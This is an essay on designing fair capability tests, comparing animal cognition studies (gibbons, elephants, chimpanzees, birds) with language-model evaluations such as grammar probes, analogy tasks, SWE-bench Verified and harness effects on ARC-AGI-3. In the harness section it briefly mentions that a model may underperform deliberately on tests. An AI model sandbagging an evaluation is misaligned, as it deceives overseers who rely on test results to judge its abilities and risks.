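In a string test, an experimenter ties a string to food that is out of reach and watches whether the animal pulls the string. Gibbons did badly when the strings lay flat on the floor. They use their hands as hooks for swinging from branches, and their very long fingers are poor at picking up something thin from a flat surface. In 1967 Benjamin Beck reported that gibbons solved string problems once he had raised the strings to where they could grip them. This explanation also fits a 1914 report by the French zoologist Louis Boutan, who gave a young gibbon a food box with a handle on its lid. She tried for a few seconds to reach through the wire front, then went to the lid and pulled the handle.

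It is also easier for a gibbon to pull a raised string without understanding what the string does. If there is only one string, a gibbon that pulls anything within reach will get the food. If there are two strings and only one is tied to food, such a gibbon will choose correctly half the time.

Elephants may have failed a different test because they had a poor view. To find out whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, psychologists mark its head in a spot it can see only in the mirror, then watch whether it touches the mark. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had shown no sign of recognising themselves. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that the mirror had been too small, and too far away for the elephants to explore with their trunks. They put up a mirror nearly 2.5 metres square in the elephant yard at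 the Bronx Zoo.

Three elephants examined it. Two tried to look over and behind it, and one of these, Maxine, used her trunk to pull her ear towards the mirror. A keeper then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and, on the other side, an invisible cross in paint that should have felt and smelled the same. An elephant called Happy touched her head on or near the white cross 12 times while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. She never touched the invisible cross. Maxine and the third elephant, Patty, did not pass, and Happy ignored the mark whenever the keepers painted her again. Gordon Gallup, who devised the mark test, nevertheless called the evidence "compelling" in the Los Angeles Times' *But do they all think they’re fat?*

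The evidence comes from one elephant, Happy, on one day. Plotnik and colleagues argue that the later failures mean little, because animals soon learn that the mark is unimportant, and elephants that throw mud over themselves may not care about a bit of paint. That is plausible, but it means that ignoring the mark can never count as evidence against self-recognition, even though touching it counts in favor. The researchers also could not check how often Happy would touch a white cross with the mirror covered, because her companion in the yard might have reacted to it. The mirror may not explain the earlier failure either, since Povinelli's elephants could see well enough in theirs to find hidden food.

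Chimpanzees may have failed a test of what they know about seeing because they had little motive to use that knowledge. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people. The chimpanzees preferred a person facing them to one with her back turned. But they begged as readily from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone holding a bucket on her shoulder, as if they did not realise that a person has to see a gesture to respond to it.

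In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues replaced the two people with a rival chimpanzee. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. The low-ranking chimpanzee could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one of them from the dominant chimpanzee. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece. They did so even when a head start forced them to choose before the dominant chimpanzee had moved, so they were not simply reacting to where it went. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

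Hare and colleagues had simultaneously changed the partner, the risk of losing the food and the movement the chimpanzee had to make. Their result is a good reason to distrust the begging test, but it doesn't show which change mattered. The usual explanation is competition, since chimpanzees compete for food all the time and seldom get it by asking. But when Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the experiment in 2002, the low-ranking chimpanzees did not go to the hidden piece first. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues found the preference again in 2007 and suggested that the two pieces in the 2002 experiment had been too close together for the choice to matter.

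Voudouris and colleagues recount that dogs failed to find hidden rewards because they followed the container. Corsin Müller and colleagues tested the container's effect in 2014 by moving the reward in plain view. Dogs searched less accurately when the experimenter moved the reward in a container than when she moved it without one. Since the dogs could see where the reward went in both cases, an inability to track hidden objects could not have caused the difference. But only 2 of the original 42 dogs passed the controls in which the experimenter pretended to bait a hiding place. The experiment therefore discredited the old test but did not show that dogs can track hidden objects.

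Holly Miller and colleagues hid a treat in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and gave the beam a quarter turn. Dogs went to the correct container, but they could have done so by following the container, the same habit that had misled dogs in an earlier test. Kristina Pattison and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how long dogs looked at a bone. The dogs looked longer if the bone seemed to have changed size or colour while behind a screen, which suggests that they remembered the bone they could no longer see.

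### The transparent cylinder

Experience is harder to equalise than the height of a string, because researchers often do not know what an animal has encountered before. This became a problem for *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), one of the largest comparisons of animal minds. MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds for the ability to resist a tempting but useless action.

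Thirty-two of the species took the cylinder test. The experimenter puts food inside an opaque tube that is open at both ends, and the animal learns to reach in through an end. After the animal succeeds in four out of five tries, the experimenter switches to a transparent tube. The animal can now see the food through the wall but still has to reach in through an end. If it bumps into the wall first, it fails that trial. Each animal has ten trials, and the species' score is the average percentage of correct trials.

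Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted scores much more accurately than brain size relative to the body. MacLean and colleagues concluded that self-control had evolved mainly through increases in brain size. Their second test was the A-not-B test, in which an animal finds food in container A three times and then watches the experimenter move it to container B. Asian elephants, the species with the largest brains, had the lowest score of the 27 species that took it. The relation between brain size and scores on this test was weak, but it became strong when the elephants were excluded.

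Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder test to three species of the crow family. All five ravens succeeded on every trial, like the chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times larger. Jackdaws scored higher than gorillas. These results show that an animal with a small brain can score high. But all the birds had handled transparent objects since they were young. An animal that has never encountered clear plastic may bump into it because it doesn't know anything is there, even if it has good self-control.

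van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, hatched pheasants in incubators so that they could control what the birds had seen. The 81 pheasants in the analysis took two tests, a transparent cylinder and a transparent barrier, half of them in one order and half in the other. On whichever test came second, they made fewer useless pecks in their first trial than birds that had met nothing transparent before.

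The experienced pheasants were three days older, but van Horik and colleagues think this difference is too small to explain the improvement. The experienced birds were also quicker to take a worm lying in the open, so they may have been more at ease in the test arena. Motivation mattered too, as pheasants that pecked most persistently at worms under a sealed dish also pecked more at the transparent cylinder and barrier.

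Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, caught wild great tits and varied what they had in their cages before the cylinder test. Eleven birds had a small transparent wall, 11 had an empty transparent cylinder, and 11 had neither. The wall made no difference. Birds with the cylinder averaged 80%, compared with 61% for the other two groups together. Experience with one transparent object evidently does not always transfer to another, so recording only that an animal has "experience of transparency" may not be enough.

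The table combines these scores with others from the same test.

| Animal | Brain volume (cm³) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80% |
| Great tit, cylinder in cage | 0.4 | 80% |
| Domestic dog | 87 | 79% |
| Great tit, no cylinder in cage | 0.4 | 61% |
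| Song sparrow | 1.1 | 27% |

Great tits would tie with rhesus macaques for seventh place in the original ranking with a score of 80%, but would fall outside the top ten with 61%. Isaksson and colleagues prefer the higher figure for comparisons because they assume that animals in other studies were used to similar objects, but they note that MacLean and colleagues did not report what their animals had experienced. A species' place also depends on which animals researchers test. Later samples of great tits scored 38% and 41%, and squirrel monkeys had a median of 5% at one site and 60% at another.

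The ten-trial average also mixes self-control with learning. The great tits that had no cylinder in their cages improved steadily, and all had succeeded at least once by the seventh trial. Kabadayi and colleagues obtained the trial-by-trial results for the seven bird species in the original study and found that four species had improved over the ten trials. Those birds may have been learning about clear plastic. *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks* warns that they may also have been learning a routine. A bird that gets food each time it goes round to the left can learn to go left without using self-control.

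Not everyone attributes improvement to experience. Young ravens that could already take food from an opaque cylinder needed several more weeks to manage the transparent one, which *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens* interprets as self-control maturing. But ravens also gain experience as they grow up, so the effects of age and experience are hard to separate unless some birds grow up without transparent objects. *Motor self-regulation in goats (Capra aegagrus hircus) in a detour-reaching task* mentions research on dogs that found no link between experience with transparent surfaces and improvement over the trials.

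It is also unclear whether the great tits' higher score is more accurate. By pecking at the empty cylinder in their cages, they could learn that they couldn't get through the wall. This may have removed an obstacle to measuring their self-control properly, in which case the lower score of 61% is an underestimate. Or it may have weakened their urge to peck, so that they had less to control, in which case 80% is an overestimate.

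The ranking is therefore not very reliable, and the link with brain size is less certain than it looked. Captive apes have large brains, but many have also taken part in experiments throughout their lives, often with a transparent barrier between them and the experimenter. MacLean and colleagues could account for how closely the species were related, but they had no measure of experience to include.

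The same problem affects claims about which animals lack self-control altogether. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the A-not-B scores, finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and concludes that only they have this kind of self-control. But each animal had only one test trial, and Kabadayi and colleagues cite later work in which New Caledonian crows did better on the A-not-B test after learning to follow a person's hands. A crow that ignores hands may return to container A because it didn't see the food being moved, rather than because it lacks self-control.

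Even a perfectly fair cylinder test would measure something narrower than self-control, which usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. For this reason, Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, denies that the 36-species results show how self-control evolved. Parrots, for example, can wait longer than most species for a better reward, yet they do badly on the cylinder test. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether their poor scores reflect the birds' ability or a flaw in the test.

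### Comparing apes with people

MacLean and colleagues used the same procedure for every species, but a procedure that is easy for one animal can be strange to another. A *species-fair comparison* places equivalent demands on each kind of subject, given its body, senses, motives and experience. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, give the example of comparing how dolphins and elephants respond to familiar and unfamiliar people. The dolphins should be in water and the elephants on land, so that each animal is tested in a setting that is normal for it.

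Making a test equally demanding for two species is especially hard when one of them is human. In 2007 the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studies wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, objected to experiments in which children had outperformed captive apes. The children typically came from comfortable Western homes, and another human tested them, often with a parent in the room. The apes had grown up in captivity, sometimes without their mothers, and took instructions from a human through bars or a window. Boesch argued that such experiments could not show what chimpanzees in general can do.

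Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied in 2008 that poor rearing and unfair testing could not easily explain the whole pattern of results, because captive apes do well on some tasks and badly on others. In a large comparison they had published the year before with Esther Herrmann and others, chimpanzees did about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on problems about space, quantity and causes, but much worse on social problems, such as using a person's gesture to find a reward. If captivity had impaired the chimpanzees' thinking, or the bars had upset them, they should have done worse on everything.

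This is a good argument against a general handicap, but a handicap could affect social tasks alone. Bars between an ape and a tester matter more if the ape has to interpret the tester's gestures than if it has to compare two piles of food. The children had also spent two years with people who pointed at things for them. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing, preparation and test procedure. Similar problems affect the popular finding that dogs follow human pointing better than apes do. A 2019 review by Hannah Clark and colleagues found that nearly all the primates, but hardly any of the dogs, had been tested through a barrier.

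Researchers can separate the effects of species and upbringing by comparing apes raised in different ways. In 2010 Heidi Lyn and colleagues reported that chimpanzees and bonobos raised in close contact with people and language used pointing gestures better than apes with a standard laboratory upbringing. Upbringing clearly matters, so low scores from laboratory apes are weak evidence about the species. But living with people may have taught the apes to follow pointing, which would mean that other apes can learn the skill but do not yet have it. Boesch, Leavens and their colleagues are right that comparisons between apes and humans do not prove human superiority in social intelligence, but they would need matched groups to prove that there is no difference.

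### Redesigning until an animal passes

A researcher who keeps changing a test may eventually see a pass whether or not the animal has the ability. If an animal lacks the ability but has a 20% chance of passing each version, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five versions, assuming the results are independent. Each failure is also easy to explain away, because there is nearly always something about the mirror, the room or the reward that might have put the animal off.

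To avoid this, an observer has to count the failures along with the pass. In the opening example, the observer began with a probability of 0.30 that a system had a capacity. Suppose that an animal fails four tests with heavy task demands (*h* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.20) and then passes a fifth of the same kind. If the results are independent, the probability ends at 0.21, lower than it began. If the fifth test instead removes the demands and controls for shortcuts (*h* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05), the probability rises to 0.68. Someone who hears only about that fifth test will put it at 0.87. If a single obstacle caused all four failures, they count as little more than one, and the probability should be about 0.84. A redesigned test can therefore outweigh a long record of failure if it is better than the earlier tests.

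Preregistration makes failures harder to hide. Before testing, the researcher publishes a plan that specifies which obstacle she will remove, how many animals she will test, and what will count as a pass or a failure. For the elephants, such a plan could have set the number of markings and the rule for treating a mark that an elephant ignored.

The researcher should also make the same change for every group in the comparison. If great tits get a transparent cylinder in their cages for a few days, the macaques they are compared with should get one too. Otherwise the change may raise the score of whichever species the researcher favors. Where bodies differ, the change has to be equivalent rather than identical, so a string at a gibbon's shoulder height may need to hang lower for a small monkey. The new test also needs a control condition, such as Hare and colleagues' transparent barrier, which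 showed that the chimpanzees were not simply attracted to food behind barriers.

Finally, several different tests should agree. MacLean and colleagues found that species that did well on the cylinder test tended to do well on the A-not-B test, with a correlation of 0.53. Some of that agreement could come from familiarity with people and their equipment, which gives animals an advantage on both tests. Among van Horik and colleagues' pheasants, all raised in the same conditions, a bird's errors with the cylinder barely correlated with its errors with the barrier (0.12). Agreement is more persuasive when no single shortcut would work on both tests. A dog can find a treat on a turning beam by following the container, but that habit won't help it notice that a bone has changed size behind a screen.

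## Obstacles that hide abilities in AI systems

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into *tokens*, chunks of characters that often occur together. The model receives each chunk as a single unit, so it does not read digits one at a time. Voudouris and colleagues point out that common numbers such as 99 and 100 are single tokens, which causes trouble in a sum like 100100100 + 999999. When researchers reduce this problem, models do much better at arithmetic. Tokens can be an obstacle for a model, much as a string lying flat on the floor is for a gibbon.

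*Auxiliary oversight* is Millière and Rathkopf's term for the mistake of assuming that failing a test of some competence always means the system lacks it. Someone who concluded from a model's wrong answers that it can't add would be making this mistake. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers who study language models often ask whether a success shows real competence but rarely ask whether a failure shows a lack of it. A competent model may fail because of the demands of the task, because it can't do enough computation while it answers, or because one process inside it interferes with another.

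### Asking a model about grammar

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". To answer, the model must understand the question, compare the sentences and reply in the right form, all of which are separate from knowing verb agreement.

She can also leave out the question. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so she can work out how probable the model finds each sentence:

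log P(sentence) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

If the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "has" after "Every child" and 0.0005 to "have", and the rest of the sentence is equally probable either way, then the correct sentence is 40 times as probable as the incorrect one and the model passes. Because the sentences differ in only one word, their length and vocabulary hardly affect the comparison.

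Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models generally did worse when asked for a judgment than when measured by the probabilities they assigned to words. Hu and Frank then tested whether the extra demands of being asked hurt weaker models more, as extra demands do with younger children. They used 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On grammar, the gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models got larger, although it stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families. They also tested one model at different stages of its training on analogies and on predicting the last word of a passage. In both tasks, the method with fewer demands revealed the ability earlier.

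Those models are now old, and comparing probabilities is no longer always the better method. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 newer models on where to put the stress in a sentence. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. All the models did better than chance when Pasternak compared probabilities. The small models did worse when asked to choose an answer, but some larger ones did much better, and the best result, 95.3%, came from asking Google's Gemma 4 31B.

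Pasternak suggests that models seldom write words in capitals or bold type without a reason, so they assign both sentences a low probability and the comparison becomes less informative. He checked this by marking the stressed word with random symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy then fell more for probability comparisons than for direct questions, so the supposedly purer probability test had an auxiliary demand of its own.

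Tests of Ukrainian grammar show how both methods can go wrong. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) gave 19 models pairs of sentences, one of which broke a rule of standard Ukrainian. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order. Ten models chose the same position, first or second, more than 95% of the time, so their answers are very weak evidence of what they know about grammar. One of these ten had 12 billion parameters, while a model with 4 billion that had received *instruction tuning*, extra training in following requests, answered based on content about two-thirds of the time.

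The probabilities worked well for verb agreement (95% correct) but not for the vocative, the form of a Ukrainian name used to address someone. The models averaged 15% on the vocative, where guessing would have given 50%. Probabilities reflect what people write as well as the rules in grammar books, so a model could know the rule and still fail. But asking the models directly raised the average only to 33%, which gives little sign of hidden knowledge. However, a model with further training on Ukrainian scored 95% once Babarytskyi and colleagues had corrected for the extra length of vocative forms. The other models' low scores probably reflect a real gap in what they had learned.

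### Giving people and models the same help

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at verb agreement in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The people had been given instructions, training and feedback, but the models had been given only the sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

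The examples may have taught the models new abilities instead of revealing ones they already had. The training could have done the same for people, so the comparison was fairer than before, but it could not show which abilities either group had at the start.

### Computation and interference

A standard language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that this is too little for many multi-step problems if the model has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, gives the model more computation with each new token and a record of its work so far. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length, and testers can raise such a model's score on difficult mathematics by letting it write more.

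The experimental model Huginn-0125 can do extra computation without writing anything, by repeating an internal step as many times as the tester chooses. In one question, someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars "because the ____ were too big". With few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, and with more it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated the model.

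Enough computation can make a weak method look strong, because a program that tries every possibility will eventually solve many puzzles. Researchers who claim that a model can solve a kind of problem should therefore report how much computation it needs.

Researchers have found interference in small networks trained to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network may first memorise the sums in its training data and then develop a general method, but for a while it still does badly on new sums because the memorised answers get in the way. Interference can therefore hide an ability, but these networks learn only one task, so they do not show how often this happens in large language models. Interference is also hard to detect from answers alone, since a network that has the general method may make the same mistakes as one that lacks it.

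### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave people and GPT-3 a range of analogy problems, and GPT-3 matched or beat the people in most settings. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogies without training on them.

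Critics suspected that GPT-3 depended on familiar material, and tested this with *counterfactual tasks*, which change a familiar task's usual rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) used arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 5 is written 14. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) used letter-string problems with an invented alphabetical order and larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse on most kinds of problem, while people continued to do well. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar result in early 2024.

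Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these problems require the solver to count. They argued that a model has to convert letters into positions to use a scrambled alphabet, and that language models count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to find the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people, while ordinary GPT-4 did worse. On one type of problem, the version with code got nine out of ten wrong, and the one it got right was the only one where it had used code to measure the step between letters.

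However, Webb and colleagues changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. They told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the extra computation involved in writing out that reasoning. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two explanations. Either way, GPT-4's first failure was weak evidence that it could not reason by analogy.

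Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replied that solving these problems doesn't require knowing a letter's numerical position, such as twenty-first. The solver only has to see which letter comes next in the alphabet given in the question. They confirmed that the models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. On the simplest analogies, averaged over ordinary, scrambled and symbol alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Both people and models did badly on harder problems.

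Naming the next letter is only part of solving the analogy, and a model that is slightly unreliable at each step will fail more often on the whole problem. The check therefore makes Webb's explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The results of a second experiment by Lewis and Mitchell are harder to explain by counting. They used grids of digits in which the solver fills in a blank that is normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank, people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. It may have been better at continuing a text from its end than at filling a gap, which would be another auxiliary demand, but testers can explain away a model's failures as easily as an elephant's.

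People also had an advantage in the comparison, because Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for an immediate answer but let people take a couple of minutes over each problem. Lewis and Mitchell defend this choice because the claim they were testing was about solving new problems from a simple prompt. Their results support the narrower conclusion that three GPT models, answering immediately, did worse than people on unfamiliar versions of simple analogies.

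Those models are obsolete. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two more recent models largely solved analogies like a b c → a b d after seeing two examples, but did worse at moving the first letter back by one. Those analogies used ordinary strings of letters. Unfamiliar material still causes difficulty, as Beger and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5.2 ARC puzzles with symbols instead of numbers, so Lewis and Mitchell's question remains open.

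### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A task can also become too long to write out. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, used puzzles of increasing size to compare reasoning models with similar models that answered without long reasoning. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The researchers attributed this collapse to fundamental limitations of the models.

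*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the test had confused reasoning with the ability to produce a long answer. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the longer list would need about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one reply. The comment also objected that some versions of a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river, under rules about who can be left with whom, had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat for three, so a model that correctly said so would still have scored zero.

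Researchers should exclude impossible puzzles, but neither objection explains all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which can be done in 11. One likely reason is that the Tower of Hanoi is much more common online than the river puzzle.

Small errors can also make the score collapse without any change in how well the model reasons. Suppose the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, and a single mistake spoils the whole solution. It will solve 88% of seven-disk towers (127 moves), 36% of ten-disk towers and fewer than one in a thousand with 13 disks (8,191 moves). People would make mistakes over 8,191 moves too. A sharp fall in the score is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer understands the puzzle.

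The comment recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. This would avoid the output limit, but a model could then recall a program instead of working out the solution, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks. A fairer test would use a newly invented puzzle with a short solution at every size, so that the tester could make the reasoning harder without making the answer much longer.

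### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, the programming test whose problems some models had already seen, also marks some correct work as wrong. Each problem gives a model a real bug report, and automatic tests check the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

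A test might, for example, require the repaired program to use a particular name that the fault report never mentions. A skilled programmer could not know that name, but a model that had seen the original repair in its training data could reproduce it. The same flaw can therefore hide one model's ability and exaggerate another's.

Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 problems have faulty tests that can reject correct repairs. A model that repairs every problem correctly, but fails those 82 tests, scores 418 out of 500, or 84%. Another model solves only 400 of the other 418 problems but has memorized the original repairs for 40 of the 82 with faulty tests. It scores 88% and ranks higher, although it is worse at programming.

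OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models failed them, so the share with faulty tests is probably lower in the rest of the set. Rechecking failures exposes correct answers that the tests rejected, but to find wrong answers that the tests accepted, auditors also have to recheck a sample of the passes. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Whether a harness reveals ability or adds it

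*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It includes the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes it the task. The choice of harness can affect performance as much as the choice of model.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which does not favour any company's model, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context (the text a model has available as it works). Six weeks earlier, in July, the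 best score by any model was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Changing the harness therefore raised Astra's score by 37.2 points, more than the 32.5 points by which its Standard score exceeded Opus 5's.

Whether the second score reflects Astra's own ability or help from the harness depends partly on what the games are supposed to measure. A long game can produce more text than a model can use well at one time, and a harness can help by keeping a record of earlier moves. If the games are supposed to measure how well a model works out the rules of a new game, storing that record is an auxiliary demand, and the harness is like pen and paper for a student. If they are supposed to measure learning from long experience without help, remembering earlier moves is part of the ability being tested, and the harness does some of the model's work. It does even more of that work if its designers have built in knowledge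 of what is worth remembering in games of this kind.

Three experiments could help settle this. Testers could run a much weaker model with the same harness. If it also scored close to 100%, the harness would account for most of the result. They could also try a new kind of game that the harness's designers had never considered, where any advantage from tailoring the harness to ARC-AGI-3 should shrink. Finally, they could give every company's model equally good context management. If all the models improved, the Standard harness had been hiding what models in general can do.

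ARC Prize uses Astra's 62.7% score to compare it with other models, because they take the test under the same conditions. But the same conditions are not always equally demanding, as the comparisons between species showed, and a standard harness may suit some models better than others. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do for a customer with OpenAI's tools, but it measures the model and the harness together and doesn't show that Astra could do as well without that support.

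More help also changes how much evidence a pass or a failure provides. In the opening example, the basic test had *h* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.20. Suppose a very helpful harness raises *h* to 0.95 but also raises *f* to 0.60, because it does part of the task itself. A pass then raises the probability that the model itself has the ability from 0.30 to only 0.40, while a failure lowers it to 0.05. Testers who want to show that a model has an ability should therefore help it as little as a fair test allows, and those who want to show that it lacks a dangerous ability should help it as much as they can. Even then, they need to interpret a failure with care, because a model may also underperform deliberately.

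## Telling mechanisms apart by patterns of success and error

A low-ranking chimpanzee that goes for food its dominant rival can't see may be working out what the rival sees. Or it may have learned that rivals take food that their eyes are pointing at. In 2003 Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that experiments like this can't separate the two explanations. No chimpanzee can observe another's seeing, so it has to start from something it can observe:

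- A chimpanzee that reads minds infers from the direction of the rival's eyes that the rival sees the food, and from this that the rival will take it.
- A chimpanzee that reads behaviour goes straight from the direction of the eyes to the prediction that the rival will take the food.

Both chimpanzees make the same choice on every trial. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*. In the terms of the opening example, *h* and *f* are equal, so the probability of mind-reading stays at 0.30 however many chimpanzees pass.

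Povinelli and Vonk suggested letting a chimpanzee try on two visors that differ outwardly only in colour, but only one of which it can see through. Two people then each wear one of the visors, and the experimenter watches which person the chimpanzee begs from. The chimpanzee has never seen anyone act while wearing either visor, so it can't have learned how such people behave. Katja Karg and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2015, using objects that chimpanzees had learned were opaque or see-through. The chimpanzees used this knowledge when competing with a person for food, but not when following a person's gaze. Their success in competition is better evidence of mind-reading than the original competition experiment, but it isn't proof. A chimpanzee might have learned only that it can act on things behind one object and not the other, and expect the same of everyone else.

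### Signature testing

In 2022, Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues proposed a general method called *signature testing*. A *signature* is a pattern of successes, errors and limits that one mechanism would produce and its rivals would not. Researchers list the mechanisms that could produce a behaviour and work out what mistakes each should cause, where it should fail, and which new problems it should be able to solve. They then run the tests for which these predictions differ.

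Bastos and Taylor had already done something similar with kea, the New Zealand parrots that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* credits with statistical inference. The birds chose between hands that had each taken a token from a different jar, and only the good tokens earned food. The kea went by the proportion of good tokens in a jar, whereas a bird that went by their number should have gone wrong when the jar also held many bad ones. They also took account of a barrier that kept the hand from reaching the lower part of a jar, and of whether the person drawing tokens favoured the good ones. It is hard to think of a single simple rule that explains all three results, though one could explain any of them alone.

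Errors can be as informative as successes. The same encyclopedia entry mentions a 2021 study in which magic tricks fooled Eurasian jays. A very fast movement from hand to hand fooled both jays and people, but tricks in which the magician only pretended to pass the object fooled only people. Those tricks depend on expectations about what hands do, which the jays evidently didn't share.

Testing whether a skill transfers to new material can also tell mechanisms apart. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes pigeons that had to pick the picture matching one they had just seen. Pigeons trained on a set of 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those trained on sets of up to 768 learned the matching rule. Both groups could master their training, but only pigeons that learned the rule should be able to match pictures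 they have never seen.

### B against D

*Transitive inference* is the ability to work out that Ann is taller than Cat from knowing that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat. Most of the animals tested, from primates to insects, pass some version of a transitive inference test, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans*, warns against accepting these claims too quickly.

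The usual experiment has five items, A to E, such as coloured cards. The animal sees two at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Once the animal has learned these pairs, the experimenter offers B and D together for the first time. B and D have each been correct half the time, so choosing B looks like reasoning. A test of A against E would prove little, because A has always been correct and E never has.

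Reward history can still favour B. In 1991 Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues proposed that an item gains some value from the company it keeps. B has appeared beside A, which always brings food, while D has appeared beside C, which brings food only half the time. Suppose that each item passes on a fifth of its value to the item it beats:

value = share of trials on which the item is correct + 0.2 × value of the item that beats it

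This gives A a value of 1.00, B 0.70 (0.50 + 0.20), C 0.64 (0.50 + 0.14), D 0.63 and E 0.13. An animal that always picks the more valuable item gets every training pair right and also picks B over D. The values happen to fall in the right order, but they depend on reward rather than position, so changing the rewards should change the animal's choices.

An animal that does represent the order could do so in at least two ways. It could picture the items along a line, or it could remember the separate pairs and infer that B ranks above D because B ranks above C and C ranks above D. The table compares the predictions of these mechanisms with those based on reward values.

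| Test | Items along a line | Step-by-step reasoning | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against D, after equal training | B | B | B |
| B against D, after many extra trials of D over E | B | B | D |
| B against F compared with B against D, in a longer list | Easier | Harder | Slightly easier |
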